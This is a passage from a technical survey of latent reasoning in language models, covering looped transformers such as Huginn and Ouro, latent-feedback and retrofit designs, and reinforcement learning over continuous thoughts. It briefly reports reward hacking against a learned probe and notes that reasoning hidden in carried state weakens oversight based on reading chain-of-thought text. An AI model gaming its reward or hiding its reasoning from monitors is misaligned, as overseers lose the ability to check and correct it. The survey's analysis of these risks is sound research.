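Small test models had trained well with almost any kind of normalisation, but the first two attempts at full size failed. In the first, the hidden states at different positions became almost perfectly correlated, so the model produced the same state for every token and the loss stalled. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to each loop mixing the positions together a little more. For the second attempt, they rescaled the embeddings, changed the normalisation and used a learned matrix to combine $e$ with the state. The loss now fell, but the model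 had learned early on to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted held-out text equally well with one loop and with 32.

The second failure closely resembles the way latent reasoners bypass their continuous thoughts, even though Huginn had a correct next token to predict at every position. Having a target at every position therefore doesn't ensure that a model uses its recurrence. The third attempt restored the original placement of the normalisation layers, before and after each sublayer, and cut the peak learning rate to a tenth of its value in the first run. It ran for 795 billion tokens without notable problems. Because the third attempt made both changes at once, we can't tell from these runs which one mattered more.

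To measure what the loops add, Geiping and colleagues trained the same architecture with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, the single-pass model solved 1.8% of GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9.0%. By the end of training, Huginn solved 34.8% when run with 32 loops and 0% with one. The single-pass model had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but used much less compute. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn takes about as much compute per token as training a standard model with 32 billion parameters, about nine times Huginn's size.

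On general benchmarks, Huginn roughly matched OLMo-7B, an open model with twice as many parameters, trained on three times as many tokens. By the same estimate, Huginn needed about one and a half times as much compute. It did much better in maths, but its training data was weighted heavily towards maths and code.

### From eight loops to four

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, pretrained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, about ten times Huginn's total. Ouro loops its entire stack of layers and makes a prediction after every loop. A small gate also estimates the probability $p_t$ that the model should stop after loop $t$. At each position the loss is

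$$\sum_{t} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta\,H(p)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the next-token loss after loop $t$. The entropy $H(p)$ is largest when the probabilities are even. Without it, the gate tends to settle on the last loop every time. Later loops usually predict better, so they receive more weight, and the extra weight trains them to predict better still.

Ouro's first phase used eight loops, and the loss spiked while the gradients oscillated. Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four because they suspected that passing a gradient through many loops amplifies small disturbances. They made their larger model by duplicating the 24 layers to get 48, so four loops take a token through 192 layers, as many as eight loops through the original 24. The larger model trained stably, which is some indirect evidence that reusing the same weights causes more trouble than depth does. But they also enlarged the batches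 and halved $\beta$, and either change could have helped.

The Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, did well against larger ones. With four loops, the 1.4B model scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 82.4% on MATH500, compared with 72.9% and 59.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67% to the Qwen model's 73%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looping, because the models were trained on different data, and the last stage of Ouro's pretraining included worked solutions. Four loops through 1.4 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 5.6 billion, so Ouro needs less memory for its weights but doesn't save computation.

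Zhu and colleagues ran cleaner comparisons on tiny models. Models that memorised invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter, with or without loops. In another task, models had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression, modulo 23, without written steps. On the longest expressions, a three-layer model scored 11.0% when run once and 92.2% when looped four times. A model with twelve separate layers, which uses as much computation as the looped one, scored 34.8%. Looping seems to help a model combine facts but not store more of them, which would fit Ouro's strength in maths and its weaker result on MMLU.

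The gains from extra loops shrink quickly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained separate four-layer models with one to twelve loops and found that accuracy grows with the logarithm of effective depth, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The gains shrink faster within a single Ouro model. The 1.4B model's MMLU score rises by 19 points from one loop to two and by 7 from two to four, then drops by 3 at eight. The 2.6B model fine-tuned for reasoning scores 64.7% on AIME 2024 with four loops but only 39.0% with eight. Huginn, which was trained with many loop counts, still worked well at 64 loops, twice its training average.

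Looping hasn't replaced written reasoning either. The Ouro models write out their reasoning as well as looping, and they were trained on 8.3 million examples, many with worked solutions, before being tested on competition problems.

Generation also becomes slower. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every extra loop adds a full sequential pass through the shared layers, and that a standard attention cache stores separate keys and values for each loop. Zhu and colleagues avoided most of this extra memory use by keeping only the last loop's entries for generated tokens. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, and MATH500 accuracy fell by two points. Doing the same for the prompt lowered GSM8K accuracy by more than ten points. Storing fewer entries also doesn't remove the delay from running the loops in sequence.

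### Adding feedback late in pretraining

Latent feedback avoids the delay that loops add to generation. Huginn can use the previous token's final state without being trained to do so, and it converges one or two loops sooner when it starts from that state instead of noise. Other models have to learn to use the state as input, and the recent designs start this training late in pretraining to limit the extra computation.

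Wang and colleagues trained full-bandwidth transformers with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. In a test run of 200 billion tokens, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. The three-pass batches kept the loss flat for 30 passes; without them, it became unstable when the model ran more passes than in training.

This mix takes 1.28 times the compute of ordinary training. Wang and colleagues report that their models match or approach standard ones trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many if the prompt goes through the network two or three times. By those figures, the feedback saves more training compute than it adds.

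Xiong and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained the same design as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its loss matched that of a standard model trained on 18% more tokens, but the extra passes used about 25% more compute, so training a standard model on more tokens would have used that compute slightly better. However, their runs used two passes throughout the final quarter of training, without the three-pass batches that had kept Wang and colleagues' model stable, and the loss rose with further passes. The test may therefore understate what the full recipe achieves.

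Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback, did better. In their largest model, which has 4.0 billion parameters and uses 162 million per token, it raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%, compared with 46.3% for the full-bandwidth transformer. Attention Latent Feedback gained 3.1 points in mathematics but only 0.8 on knowledge questions, a pattern similar to Ouro's. All these tests score short answers with three parallel passes, so they don't show whether the model would write better solutions to long problems.

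Xiong and colleagues also found that using the extra compute for a bigger standard model gives about the same benefit when a developer can enlarge both the model and its training set. Feedback is therefore most useful when data is scarce or the model has to stay small.

ByteDance described Recycler in an October 2026 technical report. When Xiong and colleagues used only its additive connection in their 1.6B model, the loss fell by 0.0189 nats, compared with 0.0130 for the full-bandwidth transformer's gate. PonderLM-2, by Zeng and colleagues, feeds the final state through the network for an extra latent step before the next token. This adds depth for each written token, but generation then takes more than one pass per token, which loses the main advantage of latent feedback.

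### Retrofitting a finished model

The full-bandwidth transformer and Attention Latent Feedback both begin from an ordinary checkpoint, so they are partly retrofits themselves. They differ from the temporal residual mainly in how much training follows:

| Design | Parameters | Tokens trained with recurrence | Cost in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5B | 795B, all of pretraining | Shared block runs about 32 times |
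| Ouro | 1.4B and 2.6B | 7.7T, all of pretraining | Up to four passes per token |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1B | About 50B of 200B | Under 1% more arithmetic |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 4.0B | About 32B of 128B | About 1% more arithmetic |
| Temporal residual | 4.2B | 5B after pretraining | 14% to 34% lower throughput |

Those 5 billion tokens consisted of 3 billion of general, mathematical and instruction text and 2 billion of worked solutions. Cai and colleagues trained a standard copy of the model on the same data in the same order. The temporal residual adds just 2,752 parameters, in a stream of its own, yet the difference on competition maths was large:

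| Test | Standard model | Temporal residual | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.7% | 60.3% | 12.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 87.0% | 91.8% | 4.8 |

The gains were similar in two training runs with different random seeds. The average gain across five broader benchmarks was 1.5 points. The standard model already scored above 90% on two of them, GSM8K and MATH500.

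The retrofitted model also wrote solutions that were 9% to 16% shorter, which may account for part of its lead. Cai and colleagues capped solutions at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. On AIME 2025, the share of solutions that hit the limit fell from 38% to 30%. If all the additional solutions that finished were correct, they would explain 8 of the 12.6 points.

Each fine-tuning token takes about 2.9 times as much compute with the temporal residual, so fine-tuning on equal data would give the retrofit more compute than a standard model. Cai and colleagues therefore compared a retrofit fine-tuned on 0.5 billion tokens with a standard model fine-tuned on 2 billion. The standard model used 1.4 times as much compute, but the retrofit still scored 3.6 points higher on the three competitions, with a standard error of 1.1. The two performed equally well on the broader benchmarks.

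More data probably wouldn't easily close the standard model's gap in competition maths. Its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.9% and then to 67.9% as its fine-tuning data quadrupled twice. If that trend continued, 2.9 times as many tokens would add two or three points, but the full retrofit is ahead by eight.

The retrofit may not need all 5 billion tokens. A model that received the second stream only for the last 2 billion scored about the same, although with four attempts per problem the uncertainty was more than two points either way. But the tokens have to be fresh. When Cai and colleagues repeated a small fine-tuning set several times, the standard model improved sharply and the two models tied. Huang and colleagues found that feedback helps on repeated data, but they were studying pretraining.

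A short retrofit is enough to make the model depend on its carried state. When Cai and colleagues removed the state at every position, accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 70.2% to zero. This shows how thoroughly the weights had adapted, but not how much reasoning the state contains, since removing it also gives the model unfamiliar input, which can itself cause failure. A variant with an extra low-rank matrix kept about half its accuracy in the same test.

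### Filler tokens with and without a carried state

The filler test gives better evidence about what the state contains, because Cai and colleagues also ran it on a standard model trained on the same partly blanked solutions:

| Benchmark | Temporal residual, no fillers | With 1,024 fillers | Carried state set to zero | Standard model, no fillers | With 1,024 fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 21.5% | 40.0% | 20.2% | 21.1% | 19.2% |
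| MATH500 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.0% | 54.5% | 47.1% | 47.0% | 46.7% |
| BBH | 50.0% | 56.9% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.4% | 42.4% | 36.9% | 34.8% | 35.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 17.5% |

The two models start at nearly the same level on GSM8K, but only the one with a carried state benefits from the fillers. Extra positions and attention to them therefore can't explain its gain. AMC 2023 shows the opposite result, but the drop is only two answers out of 40.

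Like Coconut, the model retrofitted with the temporal residual learned to reason without text only when training removed some of the text. Models fine-tuned on complete solutions gained nothing from fillers, whether or not they had a carried state. Where fillers did help, the average gain was no larger with 4,096 than with 1,024. The evidence comes from a single run of each model, and the retrofitted one also had the extra low-rank matrix.

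### Why other retrofits gained less

Cai and colleagues compared the temporal residual with three earlier designs in their 0.5-billion-token comparison. The temporal residual lowered validation loss by 0.0040 nats. T²MLR, which feeds a middle layer's state back to an earlier layer, lowered it by 0.0015 nats, and the best version of Recycler lowered it by 0.0008 nats. The full-bandwidth transformer raised it by 0.0019 nats. T²MLR adds 0.69% to the parameter count and this version of Recycler adds 0.16%, both thousands of times more than the temporal residual adds.

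Its failure probably has to do with how it treats the token. T²MLR and Recycler can start out exactly equal to the pretrained model, with the feedback switched off, and learn to use it gradually. In the full-bandwidth transformer the input is

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e(x_t))$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and $\sigma$ squashes each gate value to between 0 and 1. The token's embedding only sets the gates, and no choice of the two matrices can turn this product back into the embedding for every token and state. The first layer therefore has to relearn its input. With the feedback switched off, the retrofitted model was almost as good as the standard one, so training hadn't damaged what it already knew.

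Cai and colleagues blame the small amount of data. Wang and colleagues trained their test run with feedback for about 50 billion tokens, a hundred times as many as this retrofit used. The comparison shows which designs adapt quickly, but not which would be best after a long pretraining run.

Ziyang Cai, the first author, is also first author of T²MLR and second author of the full-bandwidth transformer. This overlap makes careless treatment of the rival designs less likely, but it also means the three papers don't come from independent groups. The results for the temporal residual and Attention Latent Feedback each come from a single group's November 2026 preprint and still need independent replication.

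Adding loops to a trained model poses a different problem, because each layer was trained to take the previous layer's output as its input, while a loop sends the output of a block's last layer back to its first. Geiping and colleagues cite research that found the middle layers of standard transformers largely interchangeable and the first and last layers distinct, so the middle is the natural place for a loop. Zhu and colleagues describe one such conversion, Relaxed Recursive Transformers, which runs a shared block several times and gives each round its own small low-rank adjustments, so the rounds can differ a little, as the original layers did. This approach mainly saves parameters, and it doesn't show that a converted model would keep improving with more loops than it had in training.

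### Use in released models

Anyone can download Huginn and Ouro, but both are research models. Xiong and colleagues list Inkling 2 Mini (2026), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, among the looped transformers and say it runs its middle blocks three times per token. They don't say how the company trained the loop or what it gained from looping. Large companies have also supported work on both kinds of recurrence. ByteDance researchers worked on Ouro and Recycler, and two interns at Microsoft worked on the full-bandwidth transformer. These papers show interest in the methods but aren't evidence that either company uses them in its products.

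Kokotajlo and colleagues suspected that frontier developers had avoided recycled vectors because training with them was too inefficient. But the absence of latent reasoning from frontier models is weak evidence that it is hard to train, because companies rarely publish the full architecture of their best models, and some have a reason to avoid the method even if it works. Cai and colleagues note that a model trained to reason in its carried state may not show that reasoning in its text, which weakens oversight that depends on reading the text.

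*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, co-wrote it. A developer who shares their view might reject a latent reasoning model even if it was cheap to train and more accurate than a comparable model that reasons in text.

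## Reinforcement learning over continuous thoughts

Supervised training on the egg problem needs a worked solution, while reinforcement learning needs only the answer, 30, and a model that sometimes reaches it. The model attempts the problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In principle, a latent reasoner could discover useful thoughts this way that it would not have learned from any written solution.

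Reinforcement learning works only if the model's attempts differ, each attempt has a probability that training can raise or lower, and training can credit the reward to the steps that helped. Sampling written tokens meets the first two conditions automatically, but deterministic continuous thoughts meet neither.

### What GRPO needs

GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at each question and gives attempt $j$ a reward $R_j$, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of an attempt is its reward relative to the group's mean $\mu_R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

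$$\hat A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

If one of four attempts at the egg problem gives the right answer, 30, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Let $a_{j,t}$ be the token or thought at step $t$ of attempt $j$, which has $L_j$ steps. Training compares its probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that sampled it:

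$$r_{j,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{j,t} \mid x, a_{j,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{j,t} \mid x, a_{j,<t})}$$

The step then has the score

$$J_{j,t} = \min\big(r_{j,t}\hat A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{j,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_j\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

Training maximises the average of these scores, taken first over the steps of each attempt, then over the attempts in the group and finally over the questions.

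The clip removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a fraction $\epsilon$, often 0.2, while training on the same batch. The last term, which some methods drop, penalises drift from a reference model. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so only averaging over many attempts can separate the steps that helped from those that made no difference.

The probability ratio doesn't work for a deterministic thought. The network assigns probability 1 to the vector it computes and 0 to every other vector, so once a weight update changes that vector, the old thought has probability 0 under the new weights.

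### Leaving the thoughts out of the objective

Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, tried the simplest way around this by applying GRPO only to the answer tokens. The gradient still reaches the thoughts through the answer. But all attempts at a question share the same thoughts, so GRPO never compares different thoughts for the same question. The method is close to training on the final answer alone, using the model's own correct answers instead of the dataset's.

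They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with Coconut's curriculum on solutions written in sentences, then ran GRPO on 10,000 problems from another maths dataset. The share of GSM8K problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts fell from 29.9% to 24.1%. The model's low starting accuracy probably contributed, since before GRPO it solved 8.5% of MATH500 problems per attempt. At that rate, at least half of all groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer and so give GRPO no signal to learn from.

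They also tried to give each thought its own training signal. They trained a linear layer to predict from each thought whether the answer would be right, then trained the model to raise that prediction. The layer ranked right and wrong attempts well, but training was unstable. When they froze the layer, the predicted reward rose steadily but accuracy did not. They attributed this partly to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise the predicted reward without reasoning better. This is easy with a linear layer, because moving any thought along the layer's weight vector raises its predicted reward whether or not the answer changes.

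### Turning noise into a probability

Random noise can supply both the variety and the probability. Zheng and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, describe the version that CoLaR and *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt and colleagues, 2025) use. The network's output $l_t$ becomes the centre of a Gaussian distribution, and the model continues from a sample:

$$\hat l_t = l_t + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \pi_\theta(\hat l_t \mid x, \hat l_{<t}) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat l_t - l_t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

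Suppose a thought has two coordinates, the network computes (1.0, 2.0) as the centre, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. In one attempt, the sampled thought is (1.1, 1.9) and the final answer is right. The squared distance from the centre to the sample is 0.02, so the sample's log-probability is −1, leaving out a constant. An update that moves the centre halfway to the sample, to (1.05, 1.95), raises the log-probability to −0.25 and makes the sampled thought $e^{0.75} \approx 2.1$ times as likely. After a wrong answer, the update would move the centre away from the sample.

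The noise also makes the update easier to compute. The program must still sample the thoughts one after another, but once it has recorded them, the trainer can treat them as fixed inputs, like the tokens of a written solution, and score a whole attempt in one parallel pass.

Training is harder in high dimensions, however. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip in the example above takes effect once the centre has moved about a tenth of the way to the sample. For a thought with 2,048 coordinates, the same formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of the way. A single reward also reflects the combined effect of 2,048 random changes, most of which may not matter to the answer.

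Zheng and Lee applied this kind of training to several latent reasoners built on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used 80% of GSM8k-Aug for supervised training and the rest for GRPO, and averaged accuracy over four sets of maths word problems:

| Method | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| CoLaR | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Coconut | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| Coconut, then SIM-CoT | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| ATP-Latent | 45.8% | 47.7% |

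Coconut improved once the noise was a suitable size. SIM-CoT showed no stable gain when Zheng and Lee trained it with its decoder from the start, and a small gain when they added the decoder to an already trained Coconut model. They think the decoder sharpens the space of thoughts, so noise rarely leads to a useful alternative. This fits the concern that closer supervision narrows the thoughts, but the model with the decoder still ended up performing better than plain Coconut.

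ATP-Latent uses a variational autoencoder to try to keep the latent space smooth. The model predicts a mean and a spread for each thought and samples from them during supervised training. A decoder has to recover the written step from the sample, so nearby vectors must decode to the same step. A small extra network learns when to stop producing thoughts.

During GRPO, the decoder provides an additional reward for coherence, which is the share of decoded equations whose result appears in a later equation or in the answer. If the thoughts for the egg problem decode to 4\*6=24, 24−9=15 and 15\*2=30, coherence is 1. If the middle one instead decodes to 20−9=11, neither 24 nor 11 appears later, and coherence is 1/3. The bonus applies only to correct answers and adds at most a tenth to their reward. Rewarding coherence raised average accuracy by 0.9 points even without a reward for correctness.

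There is only modest evidence that the smoother space itself helps. Removing the autoencoder lowered the final average by only half a point, and Coconut, which has no autoencoder, gained the most from GRPO. Zheng and Lee also expect the coherence reward to discourage shortcuts, but a decoder can produce sensible equations from thoughts that don't affect the answer, and they don't report altering the thoughts to see whether the answer changes.

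### Three ways that noisy mixtures fail

A thought made of token embeddings offers another place for the noise. SofT-GRPO, an earlier method by Zheng and Lee, adds it to the tokens' log-probabilities:

$$g_i = \log p_i + \xi_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(g_i/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(g_u/\tau)}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i e_i$$

Each $\xi_i$ is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, so picking the token with the highest $g_i$ is the same as sampling from the original probabilities. SofT-GRPO instead keeps all the leading tokens and mixes their embeddings with the new weights $\alpha_i$. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) starts from Latent-SFT, which learns such mixtures from written solutions, and uses the ten most probable tokens. Plain GRPO made this model collapse every time, while SofT-GRPO raised its average accuracy by 0.3 points on easier problems and lowered it by 2.6 points on harder ones. The paper traces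 the failures to three causes.

The noise can push a thought into a region the model has never learned to use, and the model then often generates until it reaches the length limit. *Latent-GRPO* therefore gives attempts that reach the limit an advantage of zero and leaves them out of the group's statistics. If two of eight attempts are right, two are wrong and four never finish, counting the unfinished ones as wrong gives the right answers an advantage of 1.73 and the finished wrong ones −0.58. Leaving them out changes these values to 1 and −1. The drawback is that nothing directly discourages the model from running on.

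Even this mask helps only a model that can already reason in continuous thoughts. When Özeren and Assenmacher fed hidden states back into Qwen without preparing it first, it produced nonsense, so there were no correct answers to reinforce.

The second problem concerns the direction of the updates. For an attempt with advantage $\hat A$, the gradient on a token's log-probability is approximately

$$\hat A\,\big(1 - e^{-\Delta_i}\big), \qquad \Delta_i = g_i - \log p_i$$

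At the start of an update, $\Delta_i$ equals the noise. In a correct attempt with advantage 1, a token with noise of +1 gets a push of +0.63, while a token with noise of −1 gets −1.72. Gumbel noise is negative 37% of the time, so correct attempts often lower the probability of tokens in their own thoughts. *Latent-GRPO* calls this a misalignment between exploration and optimisation. It adds a constant to all the noise so that every $\Delta_i$ starts out positive, and it reverses the gradient if later updates on the same batch make one negative. The constant changes only the learning signal. The model samples the same thoughts as before, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax mixture weights unchanged.

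This remedy mattered most in the experiments, where accuracy collapsed on both easy and hard problems without it. The explanation is less convincing, because a downward push isn't necessarily a mistake. If an attempt succeeded with less of the token 24 in its thought than usual, making that thought more likely requires lowering the weight of 24. The size of the pushes may matter more than their sign. Within the usual noise range of −1.5 to 3, downward pushes reach 3.5 but upward ones only 0.95. Adding the constant keeps every push between 0 and about 1. The ablation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper acknowledges that the altered quantity is no longer an exact probability.

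The third problem arises when correct attempts solve the problem in different ways. In Carmen's puzzle problem, one correct solution starts with 3\*10 and another with 8\*5. A model that writes out its reasoning can give both a high probability, because sampling then commits it to one of them. A latent reasoner that runs without noise has to continue from a single vector, and reinforcing both openings can move that vector to a point between them from which neither solution follows. The risk is greatest at the first thought, because every attempt starts from the same question alone. Among the correct attempts, *Latent-GRPO* lets only the one with the highest average log-probability update the first thought, and it leaves the updates to later thoughts unchanged.

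Training without this rule gave smaller gains on easy problems and became severely unstable on hard ones. This result supports the rule, but it doesn't show directly that blended openings caused the instability. It also seems to conflict with a common argument for continuous thoughts, that one vector can usefully hold several possible next steps.

### Credit for the thoughts and credit for the text

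A wrong answer can come from a bad thought or from a bad sentence after a good thought. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the two by sampling in two layers. The model produces a whole block of thoughts at once by diffusion, starting from random vectors and removing the noise in about ten steps, guided by the question. Adding a little fresh noise at each step makes the result a sample from a Gaussian with a known mean, which provides the probabilities GRPO needs.

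For each question, the program samples $N$ blocks and then $M$ texts from each block. A block's reward is the average reward of its texts. Each text's reward is compared only with the rewards of other texts from the same block, so a text isn't penalised for the thoughts it was generated from.

Suppose one block leads to a right answer three times in four and another only once in four. The better block scores higher 56% of the time with one text from each, and 89% of the time with four texts from each.

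Kang and colleagues tested combinations of $N$ and $M$ on coding problems:

| Blocks | Texts per block | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 77.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 68.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 63.5% |
| No two-layer sampling | – | 60.0% |

They conclude that variety among the thoughts matters most and that averaging over texts helps once there are different thoughts to compare. But their formulas suggest another reason for the pattern. A lone block has no other block to be compared with, so only the text generation learns from the rewards when $N = 1$, and only the thoughts do when $M = 1$. Both can learn only in the top row. That row also uses 16 texts per question, compared with four in the middle rows, so part of its lead may come from the extra samples.

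The program pushes nearby blocks apart as it removes the noise, most strongly in the early steps, to stop them from converging. Leaving this out lowered accuracy by two to four points. A model that replaced diffusion with a sampler that draws the block in one step did far worse, reaching only 35.2% accuracy after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was already low before reinforcement learning, at 32.7%, so poor exploration doesn't explain most of its failure.

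### Sampling tokens and replaying the states

Latent feedback avoids the problem of missing probabilities because the model still samples tokens. HRPO (Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach and trains a model to pass hidden states along with its sampled tokens. But each token's probability then depends on those hidden states, so the trainer has to reproduce them exactly.

Cai and colleagues had this problem with the temporal residual. If the trainer scores the attempts with a few parallel passes, as in fine-tuning, it evaluates a slightly different model from the one that produced them. They instead store the state of every sampled token and feed the stored states back in during the update, so that one pass reproduces the sampler's computation. They credit this method to HRPO and a blog post by Yu and Xiong.

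They ran 200 steps of GRPO with and without this replay. Without replay, the trainer used three parallel passes, and the model improved faster for the first 100 steps. Then, within 50 steps, its accuracy on held-out competition problems fell from 76% to 13%, and its solutions shrank from over 10,000 tokens to about 1,000. By step 200, its accuracy had recovered only to 26%. With replay, accuracy was still rising at step 200.

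The trainer without replay also sent gradients through two state transfers, while the one with replay used three. A further run with replay and two transfers was just as stable, so gradient depth doesn't explain the collapse. The size of the mismatch might explain it, because this model came from an earlier fine-tuning recipe under which the loss changed noticeably with the number of passes. A variant with an extra low-rank matrix lost only three points without replay.

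Replay works only while the stored states match the current weights, so Cai and colleagues use each batch for a single update. Large training runs often sample with slightly older weights to keep the hardware busy. The stored states would then come from an outdated model, and replay would no longer be exact.

### Finding the right attempt

Noise can also help after training, when a model gets several attempts at a hard problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. On AIME 2024, *Latent-GRPO* reached 50.0% at pass@64 (15 of 30 problems) with the stronger of two noise levels, compared with 23.3% (seven problems) for a model trained with GRPO on written reasoning. On AIME 2025, the figures were 53.3% and 30.0%. The noise lowered the accuracy of a single attempt on both tests, so it helps only if the model gets many tries.

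Sampling more solutions doesn't always produce more distinct strategies. Kang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge what share of sampled coding solutions used distinct strategies. The share was 0.29 for the base model, 0.18 after ordinary GRPO, 0.22 after SofT-GRPO and 0.52 for LaDi-RL. Pass@128 was 76.4%, 73.2%, 71.4% and 86.1%, respectively, which is the same ranking except that SofT-GRPO came last instead of GRPO.

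A high pass@k is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt. With text, a reward model can check the written reasoning for errors. With continuous thoughts, it has to score vectors, and the evidence that it can do so is mixed. In Zheng and Lee's model, decoded coherence was higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones by about 0.6 standard deviations within a group, a real difference but with a lot of overlap. Özeren and Assenmacher's linear layer could rank attempts, but its scores became unreliable once training optimised against them. Zheng and Lee also cite work by You and colleagues (2025) that samples noisy thoughts and selects among them with a trained verifier. This improved accuracy but sacrificed the speed that makes latent reasoning attractive.

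### Gains next to token-based training

Comparing final scores can mislead, because latent and written models often enter reinforcement learning at different levels. The table gives each model's accuracy beforehand and the points it then gained:

| Study and test | Written, before | Gain | Latent, before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özeren and Assenmacher, MATH500 | 22.0% | 16.7 | 8.5% | 0.7 |
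| *Latent-GRPO*, four easier maths sets | 52.7% | 5.3 | 50.5% | 7.9 |
| *Latent-GRPO*, four harder sets | 29.9% | 7.5 | 27.0% | 14.8 |
| Kang and colleagues, maths | 35.8% | 2.0 | 41.0% | 2.4 |
| Kang and colleagues, code | 60.6% | 7.1 | 65.6% | 11.5 |
| Cai and colleagues, competition maths | 68.1% | 6.9 | 75.6% | 3.6 |

*Latent-GRPO* comes closest to comparing latent and written reasoning on equal terms, since both models started from the same base and learned from matched data. On the harder problems, the latent model averaged 1,649 steps, while the written baseline averaged 5,466 tokens. But the baseline may have been weak. On the easier sets, its training soon collapsed, while the latent run stayed stable for 10,000 training steps. On the harder sets, its training limit was 8,192 tokens, and its solutions to AIME 2024 averaged 7,500 tokens. If the same limit applied in the test, it probably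 cut off many solutions before they reached an answer.

After training, LaDi-RL led token-based GRPO by 5.7 points on maths, but it already led by 5.2 points before reinforcement learning began. The evidence that its exploration helps comes from code, where the gain from reinforcement learning was larger. In Kang and colleagues' run of the soft-token method, scores on the same coding tests rose by 4.2 points, compared with 7.1 for ordinary GRPO.

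The temporal residual still led the standard model by about four points, down from 7.5. Both models sample written tokens, so this comparison is a better test of whether a carried state survives reinforcement learning than of whether reinforcement learning can explore continuous thoughts.

Models based on Coconut, which reason in vectors that aren't built from tokens, have had the weakest results with reinforcement learning. The performance of Özeren and Assenmacher's model hardly changed. Zheng and Lee's best model averaged 47.7% after GRPO, while the same Llama model fine-tuned on written solutions, without reinforcement learning, averaged 54.3%.

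## Whether latent reasoners can beat the written reasoning they learn from

Nearly all latent reasoners learn from written solutions. If a model learns to reason only from that text, it may at best match a model that writes out its reasoning.

### What the written steps limit

Chen and colleagues argue that imitating written steps is "inherently bounded by the quality of the explicit supervision". CODI's matching loss could create such a bound. If that loss fell to zero, the student's hidden states just before the answer would equal the teacher's at every layer. The student would then give the first answer token the same probability as the teacher, so it couldn't do better on that token.

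However, the teacher in that loss reads correct steps from the dataset. A model that reasons in writing has to produce its own steps when it is tested, and one early mistake can make the later steps wrong. A student that matched its teacher perfectly should therefore score well above the usual written baseline. That baseline is another model trained on the same solutions, so the quality of the solutions, which GPT-4 wrote for GSM8k-Aug, limits what a latent reasoner can learn from them, rather than the baseline's score.

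Chen and colleagues also give a reason to expect more from continuous thoughts. Let $R$ stand for the state of the reasoning, $C$ for a written solution of $N$ tokens and $\tilde L$ for $n$ thoughts with $d$ coordinates, each of which stores $B$ reliable bits. For a question $x$ and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$,

$$I(R; C \mid x) \le N \log_2 |\mathcal{V}| \qquad\qquad I(R; \tilde L \mid x) \le n\,d\,B$$

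GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 25 written tokens can carry at most about 390 bits. A single latent thought has 768 coordinates, so at one bit per coordinate it could hold almost twice as much. But the extra capacity helps only if training rewards the model for using it well. A reconstruction loss, for example, rewards the model only for recovering the text of the step that the thought replaced. Chen and colleagues also warn that noise and spurious correlations can fill the extra capacity.

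Coconut's loss constrains the thoughts less because, as Hao and colleagues point out, it doesn't require a thought to compress the removed step. A thought could represent two possible steps at once, where a sentence would state only one. In the last stage, the loss covers only the answer, so the model could in principle find a better method than the one in the text. But the answer alone is a weak training signal, and the signals that work better tie the thoughts more closely to the text.

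### Search puzzles and arithmetic

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason in writing and with Coconut on three tasks. The steps in the table count both thoughts and written tokens, and the times are seconds per problem on an A100 GPU:

| | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, accuracy | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut, accuracy | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
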